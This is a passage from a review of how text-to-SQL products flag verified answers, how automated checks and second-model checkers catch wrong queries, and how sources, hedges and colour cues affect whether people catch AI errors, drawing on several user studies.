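An approved query stores the whole calculation, which the product reuses when a similar question comes in. Snowflake, Databricks and Microsoft all offer this, but they use it differently. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository*, the model uses the stored query to generate the SQL for a similar question. Databricks' Genie can run the stored query as it is, filling in a value such as the site from the question. Copilot in Power BI returns a stored chart when a question matches one of the chart's trigger phrases, either exactly or in meaning, according to Microsoft's *Prepare your data for AI*. "Snowboard sales over time" matches "Snowboard sales by month", but "Ski bib sales by month" does not.

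| Product | When a question matches | What marks the answer | When nothing matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Cortex Analyst | Writes SQL based on the stored query | A field in the response sent to the application names the stored query | Writes SQL from the shared definitions |
| Databricks Genie | Runs the stored query, or borrows from it if the question is only similar | A "verified answer", for the exact text of a stored query with fill-in values or for a stored function | Writes new SQL, or asks a follow-up question |
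| Microsoft Copilot in Power BI | Returns the stored chart | A checkmark and the matched phrase | Generates a new response |

A question that matches no approved query usually still gets an answer, and the only visible difference may be a missing badge, which is easy to overlook. An interface could label these answers "new query, nobody has checked it". It could instead leave such questions unanswered, but operators would then have to wait for a specialist again.

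An organisation can at least measure how well the system does when no approved query matches the question. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst evaluations* describes a test that uses selected approved queries as an answer key. The test runs on a temporary copy of the definitions with those queries removed, so the model can't reuse the answers.

### What a badge covers

People may assume a checkmark covers more than anyone has checked. If someone saved a Power BI chart of late pumps with the site filter set to North, Copilot can't override that filter, so a planner who asks about South could get the North figure with a checkmark beside it. The matched phrase wouldn't show the mismatch, because it doesn't change to reflect the filters, which are listed in a separate section headed "How Copilot arrived at this". The checkmark also appears with the model's one-sentence summary of the chart, which no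 person has approved.

One reply is to give the badge more sparingly. Genie does this by withholding it from answers based on a modified copy of an approved query. The value that Genie fills in can still be wrong, but users can change it and run the query again. The badge could also show its scope, for example "Approved rule: open jobs past their due date. Site: North. Checked by J. Doe on 3 March." Snowflake has optional fields for the name of the person who approved a query and the date.

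A precise badge doesn't help if the approved query is wrong. The condition "type is exactly 'pump'" may have been correct when it was approved and become wrong when a new colleague entered P2 as a "centrifugal pump". The planner would then get the same omission error every morning, with a badge showing that a colleague had approved the query. So approved queries need testing after approval too, and the system can reuse the tests it runs on new queries.

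### Testing the query

Three kinds of test need no language model. The first counts rows before and after a join. The pump database has five assets and seven work orders, and joining them gives seven rows, with P1 and P3 appearing twice, so counting rows would overcount the assets. A program can flag any query that counts rows after such a join, although this would be a false alarm if the planner had asked about work orders. The same test also finds lost records. If someone had typed P4 as "P-4" on W6, the join would return only six rows.

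In the second test, a program checks the parsed SQL for filters that the plant's rules require, such as "status is open" in any query about overdue work. It can also require a site filter whenever the question includes a site's name.

The third compares parts of the query with totals that the plant already knows. Suppose the inspection schedule lists three pumps at North, and the maintenance software's own screen shows five overdue jobs across all sites. The program runs the query's conditions on assets alone, to see how many pumps they select, and then its conditions on jobs alone. On the four faulty pump queries, the tests would do this:

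| Fault | Rows around the join | Required filters | Known totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts rows instead of pumps | Caught: 3 rows, 2 pumps | Missed | Missed |
| Leaves out the "open" filter | Missed | Caught | Caught: 6 overdue jobs, not 5 |
| Leaves out the site filter | Missed | Caught | Caught: 4 pumps, not 3 |
| Looks for exactly "pump" | Missed | Missed | Caught: 2 pumps, not 3 |

Comparing totals is the only one of the three checks that catches the omission error, but it needs the most upkeep because somebody has to supply the totals and keep them current. The check also needs some tolerance, since live data changes between counts. With 400 pumps, a 1% tolerance would hide the loss of P2.

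Databricks has a more flexible version in preview, called Inspect. According to *Genie Agents concepts*, it reviews a generated query and writes smaller queries to test its filter values, date ranges, joins and aggregates. If it finds a problem, it writes a new query, compares the two and returns the better one. The model decides what to test, so nobody has to write rules in advance. But if the model assumes that every pump has the type "pump", it may not test that assumption.

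### Signs of a wrong query

*SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that combines 14 warning signals. Nine come from the database, such as a condition that matches no rows or a join that uses more tables than it needs. The other five come from a language model given the question and the query. In one example, the question is how many women opened accounts at the Jesenik branch. The query searches for "jesenik" in lower case and for "Female" where the column has "F", so it returns 0, which might make someone suspicious. With those two faults corrected, a bad join would still produce a normal-looking answer of 23 instead of the correct 26.

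No single signal is reliable, so SQLens treats each as a vote. It estimates each signal's reliability from how the signals agree and disagree across many queries, without needing known correct answers, and trains a classifier on the result. When a query looks wrong, a language model picks the most serious problem and repairs it, and SQLens runs the signals again. Finally, the model compares the original query with the repaired one and keeps whichever fits the question better.

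Gong and colleagues tested this on BIRD with queries from four text-to-SQL systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, both wrote and checked the queries. For comparison, they simply asked the model whether each query was right.

| System | Errors caught by asking the model | Errors caught by SQLens | Share of SQLens's flags that were right | Queries fixed | Queries broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
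| Simple prompt | 10% | 49% | 58% | 66 | 16 |
| DIN-SQL | 43% | 76% | 82% | 303 | 20 |
| MAC-SQL | 8% | 45% | 63% | 78 | 18 |
| CHESS | 16% | 45% | 53% | 40 | 12 |

The paper's reported accuracy gain of "up to 20%" comes from DIN-SQL, which started at only 39%. CHESS, the best of the four, rose from 67.9% to 69.7%. The broken queries also matter, because each one turned a right answer into a wrong one before anyone saw it. But asking the model to debug its own queries without the signals was worse, fixing 22 of the queries from the simple prompt and breaking 21.

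The CHESS figures imply that SQLens flagged about 19% of the correct queries, while asking the model to judge its own queries flagged about 7%. SQLens still separated right from wrong queries better, with a d' (a measure of that separation) of roughly 0.75 against 0.45, though it also had a lower threshold for flagging. Even so, it is a weak detector. If 5% of 1,000 answers were wrong, SQLens would produce about 22 correct flags and 180 false ones, too many false flags for an interface to reasonably withhold every flagged answer.

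Some of the individual signals would be better for deciding which answers to block. When the signal for abnormal results flagged a query, it was right at least 98% of the time on the three systems for which Gong and colleagues report it, though it caught only 7% of the errors from MAC-SQL and 13% of those from CHESS. A system could use a signal like that to block answers and the weaker ones to choose which queries to check more closely. The full process may also be too slow for a planner waiting for an answer. Gong and colleagues intend it for checking queries offline, which would suit a store of approved queries.

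### Checking the sentence, and suggesting checks

A correct query can still lead to a false sentence, such as "3 North pumps have overdue work" when 3 is the number of jobs, not pumps. *The Data Says Otherwise* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents Aletheia, a prototype that checks the sentence itself. A language model turns the claim into a specification with the type of fact, the part of the data it concerns, the measure and the claimed value. The system then retrieves the data, recomputes the value and compares it with the claim. For the pump sentence, it would count the different North pumps with overdue work, get 2 and reject the 3. An interface could then mark the claim in red, as the interface in Law and colleagues' experiment did.

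Fu and colleagues tested the language-model component of Aletheia on 400 claims, and had 20 people review claims with the evidence shown as a table or a chart. People were faster with charts for 7 of the 13 types of fact and more confident with them for all 13. Aletheia checks whether a claim agrees with the data, not whether the reasoning behind it is sound. It would confirm a claim about a borough's average nitrogen dioxide level that matched the data, even if the sensors were badly placed.

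MUSE leaves more to the person. It runs alongside an AI agent doing a data analysis, reads the agent's logs and attaches warnings to suspicious steps. In one scenario, it warns a sales manager that a step deletes every row with a missing value, including early sales records that might be useful. The manager can ask why or choose one of three repairs. People can also select a figure and ask for help verifying it. MUSE then suggests several checks and, if necessary, writes a script to run the chosen one without changing the agent's work.

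Fifteen people tried to build prediction models with an agent. Five saw the agent's raw logs, five saw summaries with warnings, and five used MUSE, which had the same kind of warnings but let people act on them directly. The group with raw logs succeeded at half of its tasks, and the other two groups each succeeded at 90%. People fixed an average of 2.8 warnings with MUSE and 0.8 with the summaries, so warnings seem to be much more useful when people can act on them directly.

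The most common warnings, 56% of the total, concerned assumptions about the data that the agent hadn't verified. "Every pump has the type 'pump'" would be such an assumption. Yet people asked for only two revisions in response to warnings about the subject or structure of the data, compared with seven for warnings about how the agent had tested its model. Chen, Tong and colleagues suggest that people prefer warnings with an obvious fix to those that need knowledge of the field. But the participants were working with unfamiliar data, whereas operators know their field, so the warnings that need such knowledge may be the ones to leave to operators.

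### A second model as the checker

The easiest automatic check to set up is a second language model that accepts or rejects the first one's answer. The first model can usually supply an account of how it reached the answer, and a confident account might fool the checker. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens, using five models as checkers. The study had no human participants, so its results may not hold for operators.

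Each of the 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several criteria. An overseer saw the candidates, some customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which was either right or broke exactly one criterion. The reviews always included the one that revealed the error. In one task, for example, the wrong recommendation was too expensive, and a review complained about an $80 meal for two. The researchers varied the assistant's account of its work from none to eight steps, including a claim to have checked the criterion that the wrong recommendation broke. They also varied whether each review was labelled with the restaurant it described. Three runs of every combination produced 4,551 usable judgments.

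The overseers caught between 99.3% and 100% of the errors, however long the account was, and nearly always named the broken criterion. The false alarms changed much more. These are the shares of right recommendations that each overseer rejected:

| Overseer | Reviews unlabelled, no account | Reviews unlabelled, longest account | Reviews labelled, longest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-next-80b | 58% | 96% | 65% |
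| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

Two Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% without labels. Averaged over all five models, d' stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7 while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, so the overseers were about as good at telling right from wrong as before, but more suspicious.

Without labels, the overseers said in about 60% of false alarms that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated that complaint. But false alarms still rose with longer accounts in the three models in the table, partly because the overseers treated a criterion that no review confirmed as one that the restaurant had failed. Qwen's stated confidence didn't help identify these cases, since it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when the model correctly accepted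 one.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that, when right and wrong answers are equally common, giving the overseer a detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 5% of answers were wrong, the figure would be nearly 300 at the same rates. So a checker for pump queries should probably get the question, the query and the source records, with W4 clearly labelled as a job on P3, and little or nothing of what the first model wrote about its own work.

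The near-perfect detection doesn't show that a checker would catch omission errors. The overseer could always see the evidence against a wrong recommendation, whereas P2 would be missing from the records that the checker receives.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

A checker that interprets the question and the database in the same way as the query writer will approve the writer's mistakes. This could be a serious problem. In the SQLens results, the model that had written the queries caught at most 16% of the errors for three of the four systems when asked directly. Gong and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to favour their own output, although some of the errors may have been hard to detect.

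*SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) proposes a stricter comparison. A model translates the question into SQL twice, ideally with one query written for speed and the other for readability. The system then uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to try to prove that the two queries give the same answer on every possible database. Such a proof is a much stronger check than comparing results on today's records, where a query that counts jobs and one that counts pumps can return the same figure by chance.

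Gadgil and colleagues accept that they can't prove a translation correct, since there is no correct version to compare it with, but they argue that a wrong translation is unlikely to pass. That seems right for slips, such as a filter that is in one version but missing from the other, but less convincing for misunderstandings. If both versions search for exactly "pump", they may well be equivalent and both leave out P2.

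The best reply to the objection is to use checks that draw on different sources of information. A judge from another company may help a little, as adding Claude to GPT-4o did in Richardson's tests, but those judges were not given query results. The database signals in SQLens come from the data itself and generally had better coverage and precision than its model signals. Known totals can be even more independent. If the inspection schedule's count of three North pumps comes from someone who walked round the site, it doesn't depend on how anyone entered P2's type.

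## Do sources and doubt signals make people more discerning, or only more or less trusting?

Some wrong answers will get past any automatic check, and the operator then has to catch them using what the screen shows. Source links and doubt signals could help operators tell right answers from wrong ones (a higher d'), or they could only make operators more or less likely to reject any answer, right or wrong (a shift in c). An experiment can distinguish these effects only if it reports how people responded to both right and wrong answers, and several well-known experiments don't report both.

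Most of the evidence comes from questions about general knowledge, medicine, cars and scientific papers. How much of it applies to figures from a database depends on why each feature worked or failed.

### Sources and explanations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote all the answers. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Some of those with citations saw links to the top web results for the answer, and the rest saw links picked at random from other people's questions.

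People trusted answers more when they had citations, and one citation raised trust as much as five did. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, but Ding and colleagues report that they still raised it compared with no citations.

People checked citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), by hovering over one to see its web address, and they trusted those answers less. When the citations were random, the answers they checked had an average trust rating of 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. The data don't show whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already had doubts.

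This experiment shows that trust changed, but not whether people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because nobody recorded which answers were right. The extra trust had little to do with the quality of the answers, since GPT-4 wrote them in the same way for every group and a program added the links afterwards. A similar fault in a plant would be a link that opens some work orders, but not the ones behind the figure. If hardly anyone opens it, such a link could raise trust nearly as much as a correct one.

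Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured what people did with right and wrong answers separately. Their 308 participants each answered eight hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta suggested an answer each time and was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to web pages, or with both. A participant whose final answer differed from Theta's had in effect rejected it:

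| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (H) | Right answers rejected (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The last two columns, d' and c, are calculated from the rejection rates. They describe the group as a whole because each person saw only one answer of each kind. A negative d' means people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible. The differences between rows therefore matter more than the values themselves.

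Explanations mostly made people more trusting. People accepted more answers, both right and wrong, and the small rise in d', a measure of how well they told the two apart, could easily be chance. Sources made people more discerning, raising d' by about 0.5 with little change in their threshold for accepting an answer. Adding an explanation to the sources undid much of the practical benefit. People caught 23.1% of wrong answers instead of 31.8%, with hardly any change in d'.

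Sources helped people catch Theta's errors, but a questionnaire alone could have led the researchers to conclude that sources made people overconfident. When Theta was wrong, participants' average confidence in their own final answer was 5.43 out of 7 with sources and 4.92 with Theta's answer alone.

The benefit was largest when people opened a source:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' |
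|---|---|---|---|
| No sources offered | 19.5% | 27.3% | −0.26 |
| Sources offered, none opened | 24.2% | 25.2% | −0.03 |
| At least one source opened | 37.0% | 18.3% | 0.57 |

Participants chose whether to open a source, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. Those who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the pages were real and mostly accurate. Finding the relevant sentence on a web page and noticing that it conflicts with the answer takes some work.

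People can notice a contradiction within an explanation without opening a source. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to a question about Brazil's share of its continent's population, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 16.7% of those with a consistent one. None of the right answers had such a contradiction, so this cue never led people to reject a right answer. A real system would probably also write contradictory explanations for some right answers. The researchers didn't introduce the contradictions deliberately, so people may have done better on those three questions because they were easier.

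Sources might help more if the interface matched them to the answer's claims for the reader. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that splits both an answer and the papers behind it into separate claims and matches them up. It marks claims in the answer that have no support and lists claims in the papers that the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers edited two texts that a language model had written about Mars missions, one with this interface and one with ordinary links to passages in the papers.

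Participants' trust in the model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary links. But they kept about as much of the model's text either way. On a scale where 1 means a person changed nothing, they averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with links, a difference well within chance. They had roughly 20 minutes for each text, and the system was slow to respond. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

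It's hard to say whether PaperTrail made anyone more discerning. Reliance was measured by the number of words people changed, so fixing an error counted the same as rewording a correct sentence. The study also had only 26 participants, too few to rule out a modest change. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a drop in trust as evidence that people are checking better.

The list of omitted claims is also one of the few displays designed to show what an answer leaves out. It was feasible because there were only four papers to compare with the answer. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't measure whether people noticed the omissions.

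### Hedges and colours

A sign of doubt is informative only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, deliberately removed that connection by choosing at random which answers would express doubt. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight, and everyone could also search the web. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", or in general terms, such as "It's not clear, but", depending on the group.

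| Group and answer | Wrong answers rejected (H) | Right answers rejected (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges: answer without hedge | 43.6% | 7.8% | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| First-person hedges: answer with hedge | 52.0% | 10.8% | 1.29 | 0.59 |
| General hedges: answer without hedge | 32.8% | 5.2% | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| General hedges: answer with hedge | 48.0% | 16.9% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| No hedges on any answer | 33.0% | 11.5% | 0.76 | 0.82 |

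Within each group, a hedge lowered the threshold but didn't raise d', and the general wording may even have reduced d'. This is the expected effect of a warning placed at random, which can make people more careful about an answer but can't help them identify which answers need that care.

Overall accuracy still rose from 63.9% for people who saw no hedges to 72.8% for those who saw first-person ones. Rejecting more answers raised accuracy partly because half of the answers were wrong. Suppose instead that only 5% of 1,000 answers were wrong and the system hedged all 1,000. At the rates in the table, first-person hedges would help people catch about 4 more errors but cause about 29 more false alarms. General hedges would help them catch about 8 more errors but cause about 111 more false alarms, and planners would soon learn to skip a hedge that opened every answer.

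Hedges may also have made people more discerning. Even on answers without a hedge, people in the first-person group had a d' of 1.26, compared with 0.76 for the group that never saw hedges. Seeing occasional hedges may have reminded them to check other answers too. But this comparison comes from an exploratory analysis that used separate statistical models, and the groups may have differed by chance. The first-person wording also made people less willing to use the system again, which would matter in a plant that wanted its staff to use it.

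People who never saw the AI's answers did best, answering 74.2% of questions correctly. They could find the facts on the web themselves. A planner who can't write a query doesn't have that option, so for operators the useful comparison is between displays.

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested a sign of doubt that was usually accurate. Participants chose between pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. In a first experiment without any signs of doubt, 51 people used a search tool built on GPT-3.5. For the last pair, the tool often gave one car's cargo space with the rear seats up, when the task called for the space with the seats folded down. Everyone accepted what the tool gave them. The 27 people who ended up with wrong information all chose the wrong car, and the 24 who ended up with the right information all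 chose the right one.

That error resembles many silent errors in databases, because the figure was a real measurement of the car but not quite the one requested. A count of late jobs reported as a count of late pumps is wrong in the same way.

In the second experiment, 120 people in three groups used a tool built on GPT-3. Two groups saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and one of those groups also saw the other measurements in green. On the hard comparison, 26% of people without colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. On the two easy comparisons, accuracy was high in all three groups.

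The colours therefore helped with wrong answers and did no visible harm with right ones, which suggests that they made people more discerning. People's follow-up searches also suggest this. Among those with colours who had asked for the whole comparison in one go, 5 of 24 searched again when the first answer was right, and 15 of 31 when it was wrong. If a second search counts as a rejection, that gives a d' of about 0.8. Without colours, only 2 of 19 people searched again in either case. The pattern is fairly clear, although the numbers are small, and the right answers all came from one comparison and the wrong ones from another.

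People rated the tool's reliability at 4.1 out of 5 without colours, 3.8 with red only and 4.0 with both colours, but these differences could be due to chance. The colours therefore changed what people did without clearly changing how much they trusted the tool, whereas PaperTrail lowered trust but had little effect on behaviour.

The colours matched the model's accuracy as well as they did because of how the researchers set up the experiment. They put the true measurements in the model's instructions for every search except the first one in the hard comparison. The model therefore gave low-confidence, often wrong answers on that search and high-confidence, correct answers on the others. Anyone who searched again also got the correct figures.

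### Two candidate answers

Another way to show doubt is to show the alternatives. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on the questions about which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The questions covered long texts, science, logic and suspicious behaviour by AI assistants. Forty-six people saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, and other people answered the same questions without help. These are the shares of correct answers on the 122 questions in the final test:

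| | Without help | With two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The gain of 17.4 percentage points when the model was right is very unlikely to be chance. The gain of 5.3 points when it was wrong could be. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues conclude that people relied too much on the suggestions. People did adopt one in 61% of cases when the model was wrong, compared with 77% when it was right. If adopting a suggestion counts as accepting the answer, those figures give a d' of about 0.46 and a c of about 0.51. People could tell right from wrong to some extent, then, but not well. (The estimate is rough, because the second candidate was sometimes right when the model's main answer was wrong.)

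The experiment can't show whether a second candidate answer helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, because no group saw only one answer. The margins of error are also wide enough that the two gains might not differ. But people usually went along with the model, even though it was wrong on most of these questions.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues read through individual questions and found that suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people seemed to use wrong suggestions as a shortcut. They also tended to favour the first candidate, even when the second was right.

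This suggests that the content of the two candidates matters. A planner who sees "3 late jobs, on 2 pumps" can easily check the answer, because they know whether they asked about jobs or pumps. If the screen shows only that one version of the query returned 3 and another returned 2, the planner has no easy way to choose and may well take the first.

Participants in these experiments mostly had no initial answer of their own. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports quite different behaviour among people who did. It combined ten datasets, covering over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people rejected 80% of its wrong advice, but also 66% of its right advice. That gives a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63. They were far more willing to reject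 an answer than people in the experiments on sources and hedges, but still poor at telling which answers to reject. In one of the datasets, expert dermatologists were no more accurate when the AI explained its advice than when it didn't.

Berger and colleagues suggest keeping the AI's advice hidden. A person and the AI each give an answer, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. These second people went against the AI 47% of the time when it was wrong and 29% of the time when it was right. That gives a d', which measures how well they told wrong answers from right ones, of about 0.48, barely higher than for people who saw the advice. The method still produced more accurate decisions in all ten datasets, mainly because the AI was right in most of the disagreements and the second person was more willing to side with it. Changing the threshold for rejecting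 the AI's answers can therefore improve decisions when people have been rejecting too many.

### Why the results differ

Sources helped when they visibly contradicted a wrong answer. In the experiment with Theta, the web pages usually contained the right fact, so they contradicted wrong answers. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta because the sources contradicted it. The random citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues couldn't do this because they were about something else. In the SymGen study of basketball summaries, hovering over a wrong figure revealed only the name of another field, a fairly subtle contradiction, and links didn't help people find more errors.

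People also had to look at the evidence. A red number or a contradiction in the text is in plain view, but people have to click on a source and read it. In the experiment with Theta, people spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. The extra effort probably explains why colours roughly doubled accuracy on the hard comparison of cars, while sources raised the catch rate by only 10 percentage points. People may open sources more or less often in their ordinary work, but they are unlikely to have more time for it than paid participants.

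With signs of doubt, most depended on whether the signal was accurate. Hedges placed at random moved the threshold, and colours that nearly always marked the wrong figures improved discrimination. Real confidence scores fall somewhere in between. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC can be converted into a d':

d' = √2 × z(AUROC)

In Richardson's tests, agreement between repeated queries had an AUROC of 0.61, or a d' of about 0.4. The best combination of judges reached 0.82, or a d' of about 1.3. These are upper limits for someone who has only the score, and people seldom use a score perfectly. A planner who also knows the pumps could do better. *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2025) uses a similar model to show that people can make better decisions with a less accurate AI if its confidence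 better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

Finally, people needed an easy way to act on their doubts. In the car experiment, they could just search again. The NASA researchers would have had to rewrite a technical text about papers they hadn't read, under time pressure. That may be why their trust fell but their editing didn't change.

### From web questions to database figures

The effect of citations on trust probably carries over to operators, who, like most people, are likely to take a link as a good sign without opening it. The effect of explanations may carry over too, at least when a language model writes them. In the experiment with Theta, the researchers had asked ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct, so the explanations justified wrong answers. A model that explains its own query may similarly justify a wrong query. The experiment didn't test translations of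 a query by fixed rules, so its results aren't a reason to avoid those.

The benefit of sources is harder to transfer to database answers. A web page about Brazil was written independently of Theta's answer, so it can contradict that answer. The source records behind a database figure are the ones the query selected. They can still conflict with the question, and a pump at South in an answer about North is about as plain a contradiction as the one in the Brazil explanation. But they can't reveal an omission error, because they don't include the records the query left out, so the most careful checkers might do no better on those errors than people who never click. A source that the query didn't select, such as the inspection schedule's own count of pumps, would be closer to the web pages in the experiment.

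Colours would also need adapting. In the car experiment, the model recalled each measurement from its training or instructions, so a low probability on the number was a sign that the number might be wrong. In a database system, the model usually copies the number from the query's result, so it can give "3" a very high probability even when the query was wrong. The colour would have to reflect doubt about the query instead.

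Asking again may not help either. The people who repeated their search for a car's cargo space got the right figure because the researchers had supplied it. A planner who repeats the question about late pumps may get the same mistake again, so it would be safer for the warning to lead to a different kind of check, such as a list of the values the type filter left out.

Rejecting an answer also leaves a planner with more work than it left the participants who used Theta. When Theta said yes and a participant disagreed, the participant's answer was no, and the question was settled. A planner who rejects a count of 3 still doesn't know that the right count is 2, so someone has to find the fault or count the pumps another way, possibly while the crew waits. Operators might therefore accept doubtful figures that they would have rejected in a yes-or-no experiment. Catch rates from web questions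 could be too optimistic as a result, even without the unusually high share of wrong answers in most of these studies.

Operators, however, know far more about their work than the participants knew about their questions, which researchers chose partly because people wouldn't know the answers. A planner who walked past P2 yesterday may know that its job is late, which a stranger couldn't have learned from any display. But the data on people who had their own view suggest that this knowledge could also cause more false alarms. A planner who expects five late pumps might reject a correct answer of two, particularly after the maintenance crew has had a good month. Showing the records would probably help most here, because the planner could see that the crew had closed the other jobs.

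The experiments on web questions suggest that evidence that could contradict a figure should appear next to it rather than behind a link, but this may not hold for database answers. To test it properly, researchers would need to plant errors in database answers, both by including records that don't belong and by leaving out records that do, then measure how often operators catch the errors and how often they reject correct answers.

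## Can people who do not read SQL catch a wrong query?

Researchers have come closest to testing this in a handful of studies where people repaired or reviewed SQL. Most participants knew some SQL and few had any connection with the data, so the results apply only loosely to operators. The results also seem to conflict. People did much better with SQLucid's editable explanations than with two older tools, DIY and MISP, but in an earlier experiment neither of those tools clearly beat a plain box for editing the SQL.

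### Three repair aids against a text box

*An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes that earlier experiment. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports it again, alongside new work on why models make errors. The researchers recruited 26 people on a US university campus, of whom nine were new to SQL, ten knew the basics and seven were experienced.

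Each person spent 45 minutes repairing wrong queries that text-to-SQL models had written for the Spider benchmark. A program chose each query at random and also chose whether the person got an aid. The aids were DIY, MISP and SQLVis; SQLVis drew the query as a diagram of linked tables and columns. Without an aid, people had only the query and its result.

| | Correct repairs | Average time per correct repair | Ranked most useful by | Ranked least useful by |
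|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the SQL | 55% | 110 s | 7 people | 6 people |
| DIY (steps and menus) | 56% | 111 s | 13 | 0 |
| SQLVis (diagram) | 60% | 116 s | 5 | 4 |
| MISP (dialogue) | 53% | 129 s | 1 | 16 |

The aids made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.82) or time (p = 0.52). On easy queries, though, they slowed people down. Plain editing took 32 seconds on average, and the dialogue took 96.

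People had good reasons to dislike the dialogue. When one participant asked it to change a column in the SELECT clause, it also changed a column in the JOIN. It didn't explain its new queries, so people had to check each one from scratch.

These results are less discouraging for operators than they look. Seventeen of the 26 participants could at least follow SQL syntax, but a text box is no use to an operator who can't write SQL. Without DIY, that operator would probably have to give up or find a specialist.

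The way Ning and colleagues sorted the results may also have hidden some of the aids' benefit. If someone ignored an aid and edited the SQL directly, the researchers counted the answer as plain editing. Experienced users ignored DIY for 47% of the queries that offered it, and novices for 14%, so the plain-editing results probably include extra answers from experienced users. People repaired 21% of hard queries when they used plain editing and 36% when they used DIY or SQLVis, but the difference could easily be chance because these percentages appear to represent 3 and 5 answers out of 14.

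The experiment also can't measure a catch rate or a false-alarm rate, because every query in it was wrong. Participants never had to decide whether to leave a query alone, which is the right choice for most answers an operator sees.

### Why SQLucid did better

Both results can be true, because the SQLucid study had no plain-editing group and Ning and colleagues didn't test SQLucid. People clearly improved on the queries that SQLucid first gave them, and they did better with it than with DIY or MISP, but neither of those two tools had beaten plain editing.

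Ning and colleagues think the aids they tested did badly mainly because the errors were hard. Their study used complex queries that good models had got wrong, while earlier evaluations used simpler mistakes. But SQLucid's questions came from the same benchmark, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation.

The mix of right and wrong queries matters more when comparing the SQLucid study with Ning and colleagues' experiment. About half of the first queries in the SQLucid study were already right, and people only had to leave them alone. Assuming they always did, SQLucid's users repaired about 71% of the wrong queries and DIY's users about 37%. These figures are rough because people didn't complete every question. The mix can explain why the overall scores were higher than in Ning and colleagues' experiment, but not why SQLucid's users did better than DIY's, since both groups started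 from the same queries.

SQLucid's builders may also have explained or tuned their own tool better than its rivals. Ning and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SQLucid, had no such stake in DIY, SQLVis or MISP, but they had to rebuild DIY from its published description because its code wasn't public. Someone outside both groups would need to repeat the comparison to settle how much this matters.

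The most convincing explanation is that SQLucid lets people check their own repairs. DIY gave people little help in judging whether a change had worked, and one participant said, "I did not trust my own edits". SQLucid addresses this complaint by updating its explanation of the query after an edit. It also lets people edit clause by clause, which addresses the dialogue's tendency to add errors. However, no experiment has isolated the effect of the updated explanation, for example by giving half of the users one that stays the same after they edit.

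### Faster answers, but no more right ones

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, instead tested whether people do better when they review a model's SQL than when they write their own. They hired 20 people with SQL experience through Upwork, a freelancing site, to answer the same 12 questions. Ten people wrote SQL by hand in Snowflake. The other ten used SQL-LLM, a system built on GPT-4o, now an old model. It displayed its query next to the question and let people edit the query before running it.

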